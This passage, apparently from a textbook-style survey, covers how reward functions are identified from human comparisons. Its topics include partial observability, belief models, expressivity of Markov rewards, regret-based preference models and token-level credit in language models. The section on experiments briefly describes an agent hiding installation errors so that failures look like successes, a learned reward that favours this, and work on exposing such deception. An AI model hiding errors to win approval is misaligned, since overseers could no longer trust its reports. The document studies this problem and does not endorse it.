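Adding such a G′ leaves the human's expected returns unchanged, so their choices stay the same. Conversely, if G and G̃ lead to the same choices, their expected returns differ by a constant c. The expected value of a constant is the constant itself under any belief, so G̃ − G − c has an expected value of zero given every observation and belongs to the kernel. It also belongs to the image, because each of its three terms can be produced by a reward function on states.

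An ambiguity in the return can leave the best policy undetermined, even in the environment that the comparisons came from, whereas potential shaping that shifts every return equally does not change which policy is best.

#### The three-state example at horizon 2

With A and B indistinguishable, a function in the kernel must be zero for ABC, and its values for AAA and AAB must satisfy

0.8 × G′(AAA) + 0.2 × G′(AAB) = 0

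The kernel therefore consists of all multiples of (1, −4, 0), in the order AAA, AAB, ABC. At horizon 2, some reward on states produces any three returns, so the image rules nothing out and the ambiguity is the whole kernel. Adding 0.6 times this vector to the true returns gives a second explanation of the same feedback:

| Sequence | True return | Alternative return |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0 | 0.6 |
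| AAB | −0.25 | −2.65 |
| ABC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected return behind XXX | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Under the alternative, the agent should stay in A, which lowers its true return by 0.5. More comparisons would not help, because the human would answer them all the same way.

Limits on the size of the rewards would exclude this alternative, since it requires rewards of about 0.34, −12.66 and 25.94. But subtracting 0.25 times the vector gives returns of −0.25, 0.75 and 0.5, which require rewards of only about −0.14, 3.86 and −5.14. These rewards make B look good and C look bad, so an agent that can use the step number would wait in A and enter B at the last moment, which is the worst of the three sequences under the true rewards.

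The ordinary learner, which ignored the human's limited view, chose the right policy here. A learner that knows the human's beliefs can therefore do worse than one that ignores them, depending on which of the returns that fit the feedback it picks. Lang and colleagues make the same point with an example in which two equally good outcomes look alike to the human and a third, recognisable outcome is better. Ordinary learning selects the third. A learner with the correct belief matrix may instead give one of the look-alikes a very high reward and the other a very low one, since only their average affects the feedback.

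#### The same example at horizon 3

One more step removes the ambiguity. AAAA and AAAB both look like XXXX, AABC looks like XXXC, and ABCC looks like XXCC. If the human again believes with probability 0.8 that XXXX means the agent stayed in A throughout, the expected returns for XXXX, XXXC and XXCC are −0.025, 0.25 and 1.

The human interprets the last two views with certainty, so the learner knows the returns of AABC and ABCC. As shown earlier, any reward on states makes the gap between these two returns twice the gap between those of AABC and AAAB. The return of AAAB is therefore 0.25 − 0.75/2 = −0.125. The expected return behind XXXX then gives

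0.8 × G(AAAA) + 0.2 × (−0.125) = −0.025

so the return of AAAA is 0. The learner has recovered all four returns (up to the usual constant), including those of two sequences that the human cannot tell apart. It has relied on knowing γ, and it can no longer use the relation between the returns to check whether people add up discounted rewards at all.

#### When hidden differences leave a trace

If observations are fixed and some sequences look alike, **B** has fewer rows than columns, so its kernel contains nonzero functions. The learner can then identify the return only if no reward on states produces one of these functions, as at horizon 3.

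The timing of observations can provide the missing information. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the agent sometimes leaves a visible state for one of two hidden states that look alike but tend to last for different lengths of time. The human might think the second hidden state is four times as likely as the first after a one-step absence, but equally likely after a two-step absence. The two absences give two different weighted averages of the hidden rewards, which are enough to determine both rewards.

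Noise can be less of a problem than missing information. Suppose two options have rewards of −1 and 2, and the human identifies either one correctly two times out of three. If the human considers both equally likely beforehand, they expect a reward of 0 when they seem to see the first option and 1 when they seem to see the second. Twice the first expectation minus the second is −1, and twice the second minus the first is 2, so a learner that knows the error rate can recover both rewards. Lang and colleagues prove that this works even if the learner does not know what the human saw on each occasion, provided that the noise can still be inverted in this way and the human uses Bayes' rule.

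### Experiments with the corrected learner

In the NumPy task, a learner that knows the human's beliefs can identify the return from the feedback. In the CUDA task it cannot, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The feedback therefore determines only an average of the rewards for success with and without suppression, and the learner may assign a very high reward to success with suppression.

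Lang and colleagues compared the learner that assumed the human saw the full state with the one that used the correct belief matrix. For each task, they computed a simulated human's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of state sequences, fitted each learner's reward to those probabilities, and calculated the best policy for that reward. For each learner, all ten training runs led to the same policy.

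| Task | Chance of success | Human's belief about a silent log | Ordinary learner | Learner that knows the beliefs | Truly best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | 0.5 that it hides a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
| CUDA | 0.1 | 0.9 that it hides a failure | Logs errors | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.9 that it means success | Stops | Default setting | Default setting |
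| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.1 that it means success | Verbose setting | Default setting | Default setting |

The learner that knew the human's beliefs found the best policy in three of the four cases, while the ordinary learner found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute the first learner's one failure to the ambiguity in the CUDA task. The second row has the same ambiguity, so they attribute the success there to luck. The two NumPy results are therefore better evidence for the theory, but they come from a tiny environment with a human whose beliefs the learner knew exactly.

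The researchers also varied the beliefs and penalties to see when the ordinary learner's behaviour changed. In the CUDA task, the learner's switch from hiding errors to logging them happened at exactly the values the formula predicts. In the NumPy task, the predictions were right in all but four settings.

### Errors in the assumed beliefs

A learner will at best know the belief matrix approximately. Theorem 5.4 shows that small errors cause only small errors in the return if the correct matrix leaves no ambiguity. Let ρ be an upper bound on the size of the error in the matrix, and let G̃ be the return whose expected values under the wrong matrix come closest to the human's. For small enough ρ,

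‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × XY(12XY² + 1)

The bars denote Euclidean length. Y measures how much **B** can stretch a return function that comes from a reward on states. X is large if **B** shrinks some such function almost to zero, so that a real difference in returns barely affects what the human expects. The same bound limits the error in every policy's score, and the regret of the policy the learner chooses is at most twice the bound.

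The guarantee can be very loose. In the three-state example at horizon 3, suppose the learner assumes the human's belief in AAAA is 0.84 when it is 0.8. Its estimate of AAAA's return is then wrong by about 0.006 and its other three estimates are correct, but the bound allows an error of about 10. Errors in the assumed belief matter more when the true belief is small. If the true belief in AAAA were 0.01 and the learner assumed 0.02, its estimate would be wrong by about 0.06, ten times as much, even though the error in the belief is a quarter of the size.

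Even an approximate matrix seems hard to obtain. Beliefs differ between people. A human who reasons by Bayes' rule also needs a prior over the policies the agent might follow, and the learner would have to know that prior too. Comparisons alone may not reveal beliefs, because comparisons depend only on beliefs and returns combined. At horizon 2, an expected return of −0.05 for the observations XXX could come from a belief of 0.8 in AAA and a return of −0.25 for AAB, or from a belief of 0.9 and a return of −0.5. Lang and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody forms beliefs about the complete state of a complex environment.

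Lang and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the dependence on **B**. One is to combine judgments based on partial views, which are easier to obtain, with a few based on full views. At horizon 2, accurate feedback from a human who can tell AAA from AAB would be enough, because it would reveal the difference between their returns. The other is to let people ask the agent about anything that affects the reward. This requires a way to get truthful answers in terms that people understand, which Lang and colleagues treat as an unsolved problem.

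Li and colleagues object that someone must specify the beliefs in this kind of model by hand, and that such specifications do not carry over to open-ended natural language tasks. Rather than correct for the human's partial view, they replace it by training a second model to examine the agent's full record and expose deception.

### Beliefs about features

A less demanding approach is to model only the properties of a trajectory that people care about. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes each trajectory by the strengths of a set of features, and defines its return as the sum of each strength multiplied by a reward for that feature. The human judges the trajectory by the strengths they believe the features have. These may differ from the real strengths even if the human saw everything, because they may not have understood what they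 saw. The earlier model is a special case in which the features are individual transitions and the believed strengths are their expected discounted counts.

The learner knows which features each trajectory really has and which ones the human believes it has, and must infer the rewards. For simplicity, Lang and Forré's main analysis assumes that people report their evaluations as numbers. The ambiguity then consists of all changes to the return that a change in rewards can cause without affecting any of these evaluations. There is no ambiguity if the true features of every trajectory are a weighted sum of the features people believe they see in the observations. If any reward for any feature is possible, this condition is also necessary.

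In one example, a human evaluates computer code by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The human evaluates four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. As far as they know, none of the four is vulnerable, so their evaluations are consistent with any reward for vulnerabilities, including a positive one, and a learner could conclude that people like insecure code.

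Adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that the human notices solves the problem. Suppose the human values valid code at 3 and this piece, which is valid but vulnerable, at −7. The reward for a vulnerability must then be −10. The learner can use this to correct the human's earlier mistake and value the code with the missed vulnerability at −7 instead of 3. So people's judgments can be informative even if some are wrong, but only because the learner knows which vulnerabilities they notice.

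Lang and Forré relax this requirement by showing that the learner can do without the human's exact features if it uses a model that covers the true one, meaning a model that can reproduce every combination of returns and evaluations the true model allows. If the covering model leaves no ambiguity, it leads to the correct return. However, a more flexible model may leave more ambiguity than the true one, and never leaves less.

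Assumptions about what people care about can offset this. In another example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button, but the human sees the grid only from below and cannot tell how high the hand or the button is. The learner knows that only presses can earn a reward. If it lets the reward for a press differ for every arrangement of hand and button, it can raise the reward for a misplaced press and lower the reward for its mirror image without changing any of the human's evaluations. If it assumes that rotating or reflecting the scene doesn't matter to the human, the ambiguity disappears.

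For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to represent both the features of a trajectory and what a human would believe about them. They draw on research with sparse autoencoders, which use a linear map to translate a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. If a similar map could translate the model's features into the human's, and its version of the human's beliefs into their actual beliefs, the model would cover the true one. The proposal is theoretical, and it would be hard to confirm that a given model meets this condition without already knowing much about what people believe.

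## When people do not judge by discounted reward

Even a person who sees every state may not choose by discounted reward. They may want something that no reward on states can express, or a reward on states may express what they want, but they may judge a clip by something other than its discounted return.

### A wish that no reward on states fits

Suppose a person wants the agent in the three-state example to visit C exactly once, as one might want a nurse to give a dose of medicine exactly once. At horizon 3, the possible sequences are AAAA and AAAB, which never visit C, AABC, which visits it once, and ABCC, which visits it twice. Let AABC be worth 1 to this person and the other three 0.

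As shown earlier, any reward on states gives returns that satisfy

G(AABC) − G(AAAB) = γ × (G(ABCC) − G(AABC))

The person ranks AABC above AAAB, so the left side must be positive. If γ is above 0, ABCC must then have a higher return than AABC, but the person ranks ABCC lower. If γ is 0, only the first state counts, so all four sequences tie. Therefore no combination of reward and discount factor can reproduce the ranking.

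Comparisons still show what each sequence is worth, because the log-odds calculation does not require returns to be sums of rewards. A learner that fits a separate number to each sequence would recover 0, 0, 1 and 0. Problems arise when the learner has to fit rewards to states instead. With β = 1, γ = 0.5 and equally many comparisons of every pair, the best-fitting rewards for A, B and C are about 0, 3.2 and −3.7.

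| Sequence | Visits to C | Worth to the person | Best-fitting return |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AAAB | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| AABC | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| ABCC | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |

An agent trained on these rewards would enter B just as the episode ends and never reach C.

### Which wishes rewards can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study this kind of failure in general. They consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, such as the one above. For each, they prove that some tasks in some environments have no matching reward, even when the reward can depend on the action and the next state.

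Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid in which the agent should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If all four constant policies are optimal, then all four moves are optimal in the starting square, and the same holds wherever their paths cross. An agent that mixes directions can then do equally well, so no reward makes only the four constant policies optimal. They also prove that letting the designer choose γ does not always help, as in the one-visit example.

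A designer can check whether a given task has a matching reward. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, an algorithm computes the occupancies of those policies and of every policy that differs from one of them by a single action. It then looks for a reward that gives the acceptable policies equal scores and the others lower scores. This search is a linear program, so the check takes polynomial time.

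*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* applied this test to random sets of policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random and not a sample of human wishes, these results do not show how often real wishes have no matching reward. The paper also proves that a task may have a matching reward in each of several environments without there being one reward that works in all of them.

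Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what a person's preferences must be like for a reward to suffice. They start from preferences between lotteries over histories. Their first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's:

- Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
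- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

These guarantee that every history h has a value u(h) and that the person ranks lotteries by expected value. One can then always define a reward as the change in u at each step, but it may depend on everything that happened before. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. It requires that putting the same transition t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five axioms hold exactly when some reward r satisfies

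u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

A preference for visiting C exactly once satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth. Under this preference, a history with one visit to C is better than a history with none. Adding an earlier visit to C to both histories reverses the preference, since the first then has two visits and the second has one. No discount γ(t) from 0 to 1 can reverse a preference.

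The theorem lets the discount vary between transitions, which gives more freedom than a single γ. In the three-state example at horizon 3, rewards of 1, 1 and 1.5 for A, B and C, with discounts of 1, 1 and 1/3 on everything that follows each state, give returns of 4, 4, 4.5 and 4. These returns match the person's values up to a constant and a scale. The match is possible because only C can follow C, so the agent never chooses between visiting C again and going elsewhere. If the agent could face the same choice between visiting C and avoiding it both before and after the first visit, varying the discount would not help either.

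Other ordinary preferences break the axioms. People who dislike risk may violate independence. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that a single reward function cannot express most tasks in each of three classes: risk-sensitive tasks, tasks with several objectives, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

A person who adds up two goals with different discount factors may not be judging by any single discounted reward, a problem that *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) addresses. Suppose a person in the three-state example has the usual rewards of 0, −1 and 4 with γ = 0.5, plus a second goal with rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and γ = 0.8. At horizon 4, the gaps in total value between successive departure times are 1.39, 0.887 and 0.597. The ratios of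 successive gaps are 0.64 and 0.67, but a single reward with a single γ would make them equal.

### Putting history into the state

The usual repair is to add to the state whatever part of the history the person cares about. For the one-visit wish at horizon 3, it is enough to split C into C1, the first visit, and C2, any later visit. The return matrix becomes

| Sequence | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
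| AAAA | 1.875 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AAAB | 1.75 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| A, A, B, C1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| A, B, C1, C2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Values of 0, 0, 1 and 0 now give rewards of 0, 0, 8 and −16, which are unique up to a constant. But the repair removes the only relation between the returns that could have been used to determine γ or test the model. With four states and four sequences, some reward fits any four values, whatever positive γ is assumed.

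Recording the whole history adds far more unknowns. At horizon 3 the agent can have ten different histories, counting unfinished ones, and comparisons determine only three differences between returns, so seven of the ten unknown rewards remain undetermined. At horizon 10 there are 66 histories and ten differences. In environments with a real choice at every step, the number of histories grows exponentially, which is one reason Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards on histories are a reasonable target for learning. As before, the undetermined rewards cause no problem while the agent stays in the same environment. With limited data, though, the learner would need some further assumption to apply what it learns about one history to another.

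*Reward Machines* (2020) describes a compromise in which the reward depends on a memory as well as the state. The memory has finitely many settings and changes as events occur. The one-visit wish needs only three settings, for no visits, one visit and more than one. A reward machine cannot keep a count that may grow without limit.

The ambiguity grows again if the learner must also infer the memory. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) notes that several machines can make the same policy optimal, and defines a minimal machine as one with the fewest memory settings. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) learns reward machines from comparisons, but also relies on a teacher who can check whether a proposed machine is correct.

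*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points out that Abel's impossibility results concern rewards defined on the environment's states, which a modeller chooses so that the next state is predictable. Those states may still leave out information needed to describe what a person wants.

### Several objectives at once

A person may also violate completeness by declining to rank two sequences because one is faster and the other safer. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that using several rewards at once removes some of the limits on what rewards can express, because any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some collection of rewards. However, comparisons provide less information about several rewards than about one.

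*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* lets raters choose among four answers: the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. If the comparisons are varied enough, they determine the sum of the objectives up to the usual constant. With two objectives, the learner cannot tell which objective is which, or how strongly they conflict. Suppose one trajectory is better than another by 3 on speed and worse by 1 on safety. A rater who is twice as sensitive to conflict would give the same answers if the differences were 2 on speed and 0 on safety, so the learner cannot tell whether the faster trajectory is less safe or equally safe. With three or more objectives, the rotations described earlier leave infinitely many possibilities.

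Despite this, the learned rewards still identify the policy that is best for the plain sum of the objectives. With two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned rewards is also best for some weighting of the true ones, as long as the designer does not underestimate the rater's sensitivity to conflict. The learner may still miss other good compromises. The model is also harder to fit than the Bradley–Terry model, because no model that meets the paper's natural requirements for the four answers has a convex loss, so training can stop at a solution that is only locally best.

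### Judging decisions by regret

Now suppose that a suitable reward exists, but people do not judge a segment by adding it up. In the regret model of Knox and colleagues, they judge how far the decisions in the segment fall short of the best ones:

regret(segment) = sum over steps t of γ^t × [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

V* and Q* are the optimal values of states and actions, as defined earlier for demonstrators but without the entropy terms. The Boltzmann formula is the same, except that negative regret replaces return.

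In the endless three-state example, state A has a value of 1.5 under the best policy. Staying there for one step lowers this to 0.75, so the regret of staying is 0.75 and the regret of moving to B is 0. With β = 1, a person who follows the regret model prefers clip AB to clip AA with probability 0.68. A person who follows the return model prefers AA with probability 0.62, because AB includes the penalty for B but ends before the reward for C.

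Knox and colleagues give a similar example in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a return of −2, but their regrets are 0 and 4, respectively. They suspect that most readers would prefer the first clip, as the regret model predicts.

#### What regret-based comparisons identify

Their Theorem 3.1 assumes unlimited comparisons of all segments of some fixed length. If people choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and choose each segment equally often when regrets are equal, the comparisons determine the set of optimal policies. The learner doesn't need to know the discount factor or the form of the noise, and the result holds even if the choices have no noise.

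The proof uses the fact that regret has a minimum of zero, which a segment reaches only if every action in it is optimal. The segments that never lose more than half their comparisons are therefore exactly the optimal ones. Together they contain exactly the optimal actions, which determine the optimal policies. Any reward and discount factor that fit the data perfectly must produce the same top-ranked segments, and therefore the same optimal policies.

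As discussed earlier, the return model lacks this guarantee when choices are noiseless, when episodes vary in length, or when segments are one step long and the discount factor is unknown. But the regret theorem identifies only the optimal policies, not the reward. It also assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour, which leaves them to solve much of the problem the agent was supposed to solve.

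#### The delivery experiment

To test the model on people, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the reward, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and either one ended the episode. Each move subtracted 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, coins added 1, and roadblocks subtracted 1. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk learned these amounts as dollars, played practice rounds, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

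Cross-entropy loss measures how well each model predicted people's answers. Lower is better, and a coin toss scores 0.69. The return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in return, people tended to prefer the clip that ended in a better position relative to where it started, which the return model cannot explain.

Rewards learned with either model led to near-optimal driving when the training set was large, but with small sets the regret model succeeded more often. The researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the return model, which did worse than random driving without that data.

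The improvement in prediction is clear but modest, and neither model comes close to predicting every answer. The participants also knew the true rewards, which raters in practice do not. Because the outcome of every move was certain, a clip's regret was the drop in the best total the van could still reach. The data therefore cannot show whether people judged the decisions or merely took into account where the van ended up.

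Other models account for people's expectations without assuming that people know the best policy. In Marklund and Van Roy's model, people judge a clip by its return plus the reward they expect afterwards. The learner can still infer their goals, whatever they believe about the future. *SP3O* (2026) also places its model between return and regret, on the grounds that people watching a clip can extrapolate what would happen next.

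### Reading regret as return

Most reward learning still assumes the return model, so it matters what a learner infers when people's choices actually follow regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* shows that when the learner fits a number to each step so that the sum of these numbers explains the choices, it finds the optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s). This is zero for the best actions and negative for all others.

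In the endless three-state example, the learner would conclude that staying in A earns −0.75 and everything else earns 0. Training an agent on this "reward" gives the right policy. No action has a positive advantage, so the best possible return from every state is zero, and an agent gets it only by always taking an optimal action. This holds for any discount factor. The advantage is also the true reward after potential shaping with V* as the potential, which puts all the information about the best action into the immediate reward. In the paper's simulations, agents learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward.

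The mistake matters more if the environment changes. In the example, both actions in B have an advantage of 0 because both lead to C. If one of them later kept the agent in B, the learned reward would make the agent indifferent between staying in B forever and moving to C.

Estimation errors can also do harm, even in the original environment. Comparisons of equally long segments do not determine an additive constant in the learned values, so the value of the best action in a state may end up above or below zero. If episodes can end early, an agent that treats these values as a reward will repeat a loop forever if it finds one with a positive total, but will hurry to end the episode if it finds only loops with negative totals. Across 1,080 simulated runs, the researchers compared agents that treated the learned values as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest value in each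 state. Performance differed in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent did better in 73 of them.

If people do judge by regret, the researchers think it is better to take the highest-rated action, since this avoids the problem and needs no further training. For cases where the learned numbers serve as a reward, they describe an imperfect way to reduce the harm by including clips that continue after the episode has ended, as described earlier for episodes of varying length. This pulls the value of the best action towards zero without requiring the designer to commit to either model.

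### Changing how people answer

Another approach is to get people to judge the way the learner assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three methods in the delivery game. They displayed each clip's return or regret, trained people to calculate it, or changed only the wording of the question. They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage judgements based on return, or which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage judgements based on regret. The table compares each group with a control group.

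| Method | Target model | People (treated/control) | Answers fit the target better? | Learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Return | 39/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | Regret | 43/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Return | 10/10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Train people | Regret | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then change the game | Return | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
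| Train people, then change the game | Regret | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Return | 9/9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9/9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the numbers requires knowing the true reward, so only the other two methods could work in practice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret training failed to carry over to a new game because calculating regret tired people. The training also had less room to help, since the untrained group's answers already fitted the regret model fairly well. They attribute the one case where learning got worse to the return model's identifiability problems.

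A further experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. Neither of two rewordings of the question shifted answers significantly towards the way of judging it was meant to encourage. One was meant to make people count where each clip ended, even when that was due to luck, but it shifted their answers significantly towards judging decisions.

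Most of these groups had only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests compared individual answers, so the results may not generalise well to other raters. But they show that the same reward can produce different data depending on the instructions. A theorem about what comparisons reveal therefore applies to a particular question as well as a particular person. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately asking more than one question. Raters can judge outcomes, which shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and also judge decisions, which shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

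### Beliefs about what the agent can do

The regret model assumes that people imagine the agent acting optimally after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* replaces that optimal policy with the policy the person expects the agent to follow. In the endless three-state example, someone who expects the agent to stay in A whenever it is there thinks that going now gains 1.5. Someone who expects it to go next time anyway thinks the gain is 0.75. With β = 1, the first person prefers AB to AA with probability 0.82, and the second does so with probability 0.68.

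Expecting too much of the agent can be dangerous. The paper describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road, and a clumsy agent trained on that preference may drive off the cliff. For noiseless comparisons of single steps, the paper proves that if the rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, relative to the most useful beliefs they could hold, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 10δ when γ = 0.9.

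Simulations on a small grid with cliffs mostly supported the idea that raters should judge by what the agent can really do. When the agent acted at random half the time, its average return was −7.4 if the simulated rater knew about the random actions and −8.5 if the rater expected perfect execution. When it acted at random only 10% of the time, however, the rater who expected perfect execution produced the better agent, with a return of 3.1 compared with 1.5.

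The researchers then tested whether beliefs affect real people's choices. Before comparing 15 pairs of driving videos, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Of 259 participants, the researchers kept 46 in each group and analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either.

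The paper recommends showing raters representative examples of the agent's current behaviour, because a designer could steer their answers by selecting the examples.

### Where the return model still holds

The return and regret models predict the same preferences when two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and have deterministic transitions. No reward can be gained after the episode ends, so a segment with return G has regret V*(start) − G. V*(start) is the same for both segments, so their difference in regret is their difference in return with the sign reversed.

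Whole episodes in the three-state example meet these conditions. The best return at horizon 2 is 0.5, so AAA, AAB and ABC, with returns of 0, −0.25 and 0.5, have regrets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0. The regrets differ by the same amounts as the returns, so both models predict the same choices. The earlier calculations from whole episodes therefore also hold for a person who judges by regret.

The person's beliefs about the agent also cancel out of the comparison. In the belief-based model, the advantages along a complete episode add up to its return minus the value that the person expected at the start, and this expected value is the same for both episodes. If chance affects the transitions, the models differ again, as in the gamble described earlier, where a good decision can lead to a loss. None of this helps with the person who wants exactly one visit to C, since no reward on states fits that preference.

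Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared whole trajectories in their work on repairing rewards, partly because returns poorly predict which of two short segments people will prefer. However, a preference between two long trajectories does not show which steps made the difference, so the learner needs more comparisons to find out.

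## Language models as a special case

Language model training meets the conditions under which the return and regret models agree. Raters usually compare two complete responses to the same prompt, so both episodes start in the same state and run to the end. Only the model's choice of words is random.

### Text as a Markov decision process

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and an action as the next token. Transitions are deterministic, because the next state is the current state with the new token added. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker.

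With the usual discount factor of 1, all tokens count equally. Even mild discounting, such as γ = 0.99 per token, would reduce the weight of a reward at the end of a 1,000-token response to about 0.00004.

A reward model usually reads the prompt and the finished response and produces one score, which training assigns to the last token. One can therefore also treat the response as a single action, so that the prompt is the only state and the episode ends after one step. Both descriptions give every policy the same expected reward, since the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Rafailov and colleagues point out that standard practice mixes the two, learning a reward for the whole response but optimising the policy token by token.

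### A response of two tokens

Suppose there is one prompt, x, and the model can write only the tokens a and b. Every response has two tokens. There are seven states and four possible sequences, and with γ = 1 the return matrix is:

| Response | x | xa | xb | xaa | xab | xba | xbb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ba | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
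| bb | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row has a 1 in a column where the other rows have 0, so the rank is four. Knowing all four returns exactly would still leave three dimensions of the seven rewards undetermined. Comparisons determine the returns only up to a constant, which leaves a fourth dimension undetermined.

Let the true returns of aa, ab, ba and bb be 0, 2, 1 and 1. The table shows two sets of rewards that produce them.

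| | x | xa | xb | xaa | xab | xba | xbb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the last token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for the first token | 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first set, the immediate reward is the same whether the response begins with a or b. In the second, a is better than b, and following a with another a is a serious mistake. People with either set would make the same choices.

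The three free dimensions correspond to the three unfinished texts, x, xa and xb. Raising the reward of an unfinished text by 1 and lowering the rewards of both its continuations by 1 changes no return, which makes it a case of potential shaping. The number of independent changes of this kind grows quickly. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, responses of length two already allow 50,001.

If the whole response is one action, only four rewards need to be learned, and comparisons determine them up to a constant. The extra ambiguity appears only when trying to determine how much each token contributed.

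A single score at the end of a long text is a weak training signal, so some researchers try to divide it among parts of the text. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces one sentence at a time with variants, measures how the reward model's score changes, and uses the results to divide the score among the sentences. It then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The shares add up to the original score, so in principle the returns stay the same. Chen and colleagues argue that dividing a noisy score directly among tokens can make training less stable, because raters judge claims and tone, not isolated tokens. In their experiments, the two-stage division made training more stable. This result supports using the division as a training aid, but it cannot show that the division matches what raters valued, because the raters' comparisons contain no information about that.

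### A state that contains the whole history

No reward on states could express the wish for exactly one visit to C, because the state did not record earlier visits. With a language model, the state contains all the text so far, so a reward on states can express the wish that a response give a warning exactly once. It is high for finished texts with one warning and low for all others. Any judgment of complete texts can be expressed as a reward in the same way.

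For a language model, the assumption that rewards belong to states therefore excludes no return function. In the three-state example at horizon 3, the assumption forced a relation between the returns, which let the learner determine the returns of two sequences that looked alike to the human. The two-token example has no such relation, because for any four returns there is a reward that produces them.

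Suppose the first token is work the rater doesn't see and the second is the final report. If the rater considers both first tokens equally likely, they expect a return of 0.5 if the report is a and 1.5 if it is b. Returns of 1, 1, 0 and 2 for aa, ab, ba and bb would lead to the same expectations. Under these returns the best response is bb, but its true return is only 1, while the true return of ab is 2. Even a learner that knew the rater's beliefs perfectly could not tell which returns are right without another assumption, such as one about which features of the hidden work matter to people.

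### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Training usually starts from a reference model that can already answer questions, and includes the penalty described earlier for moving away from it. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy maximises

expected value of r(x, y) − λ × KL(π, π_ref)

where r is the learned reward, π_ref is the reference model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' response probabilities. (Most papers call the weight β, which here stands for the reliability of raters.) Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the penalty also preserves variety in the responses.

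Written as a formula, the best policy described earlier is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which then becomes λ ln Z(x) − λ × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at most zero and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

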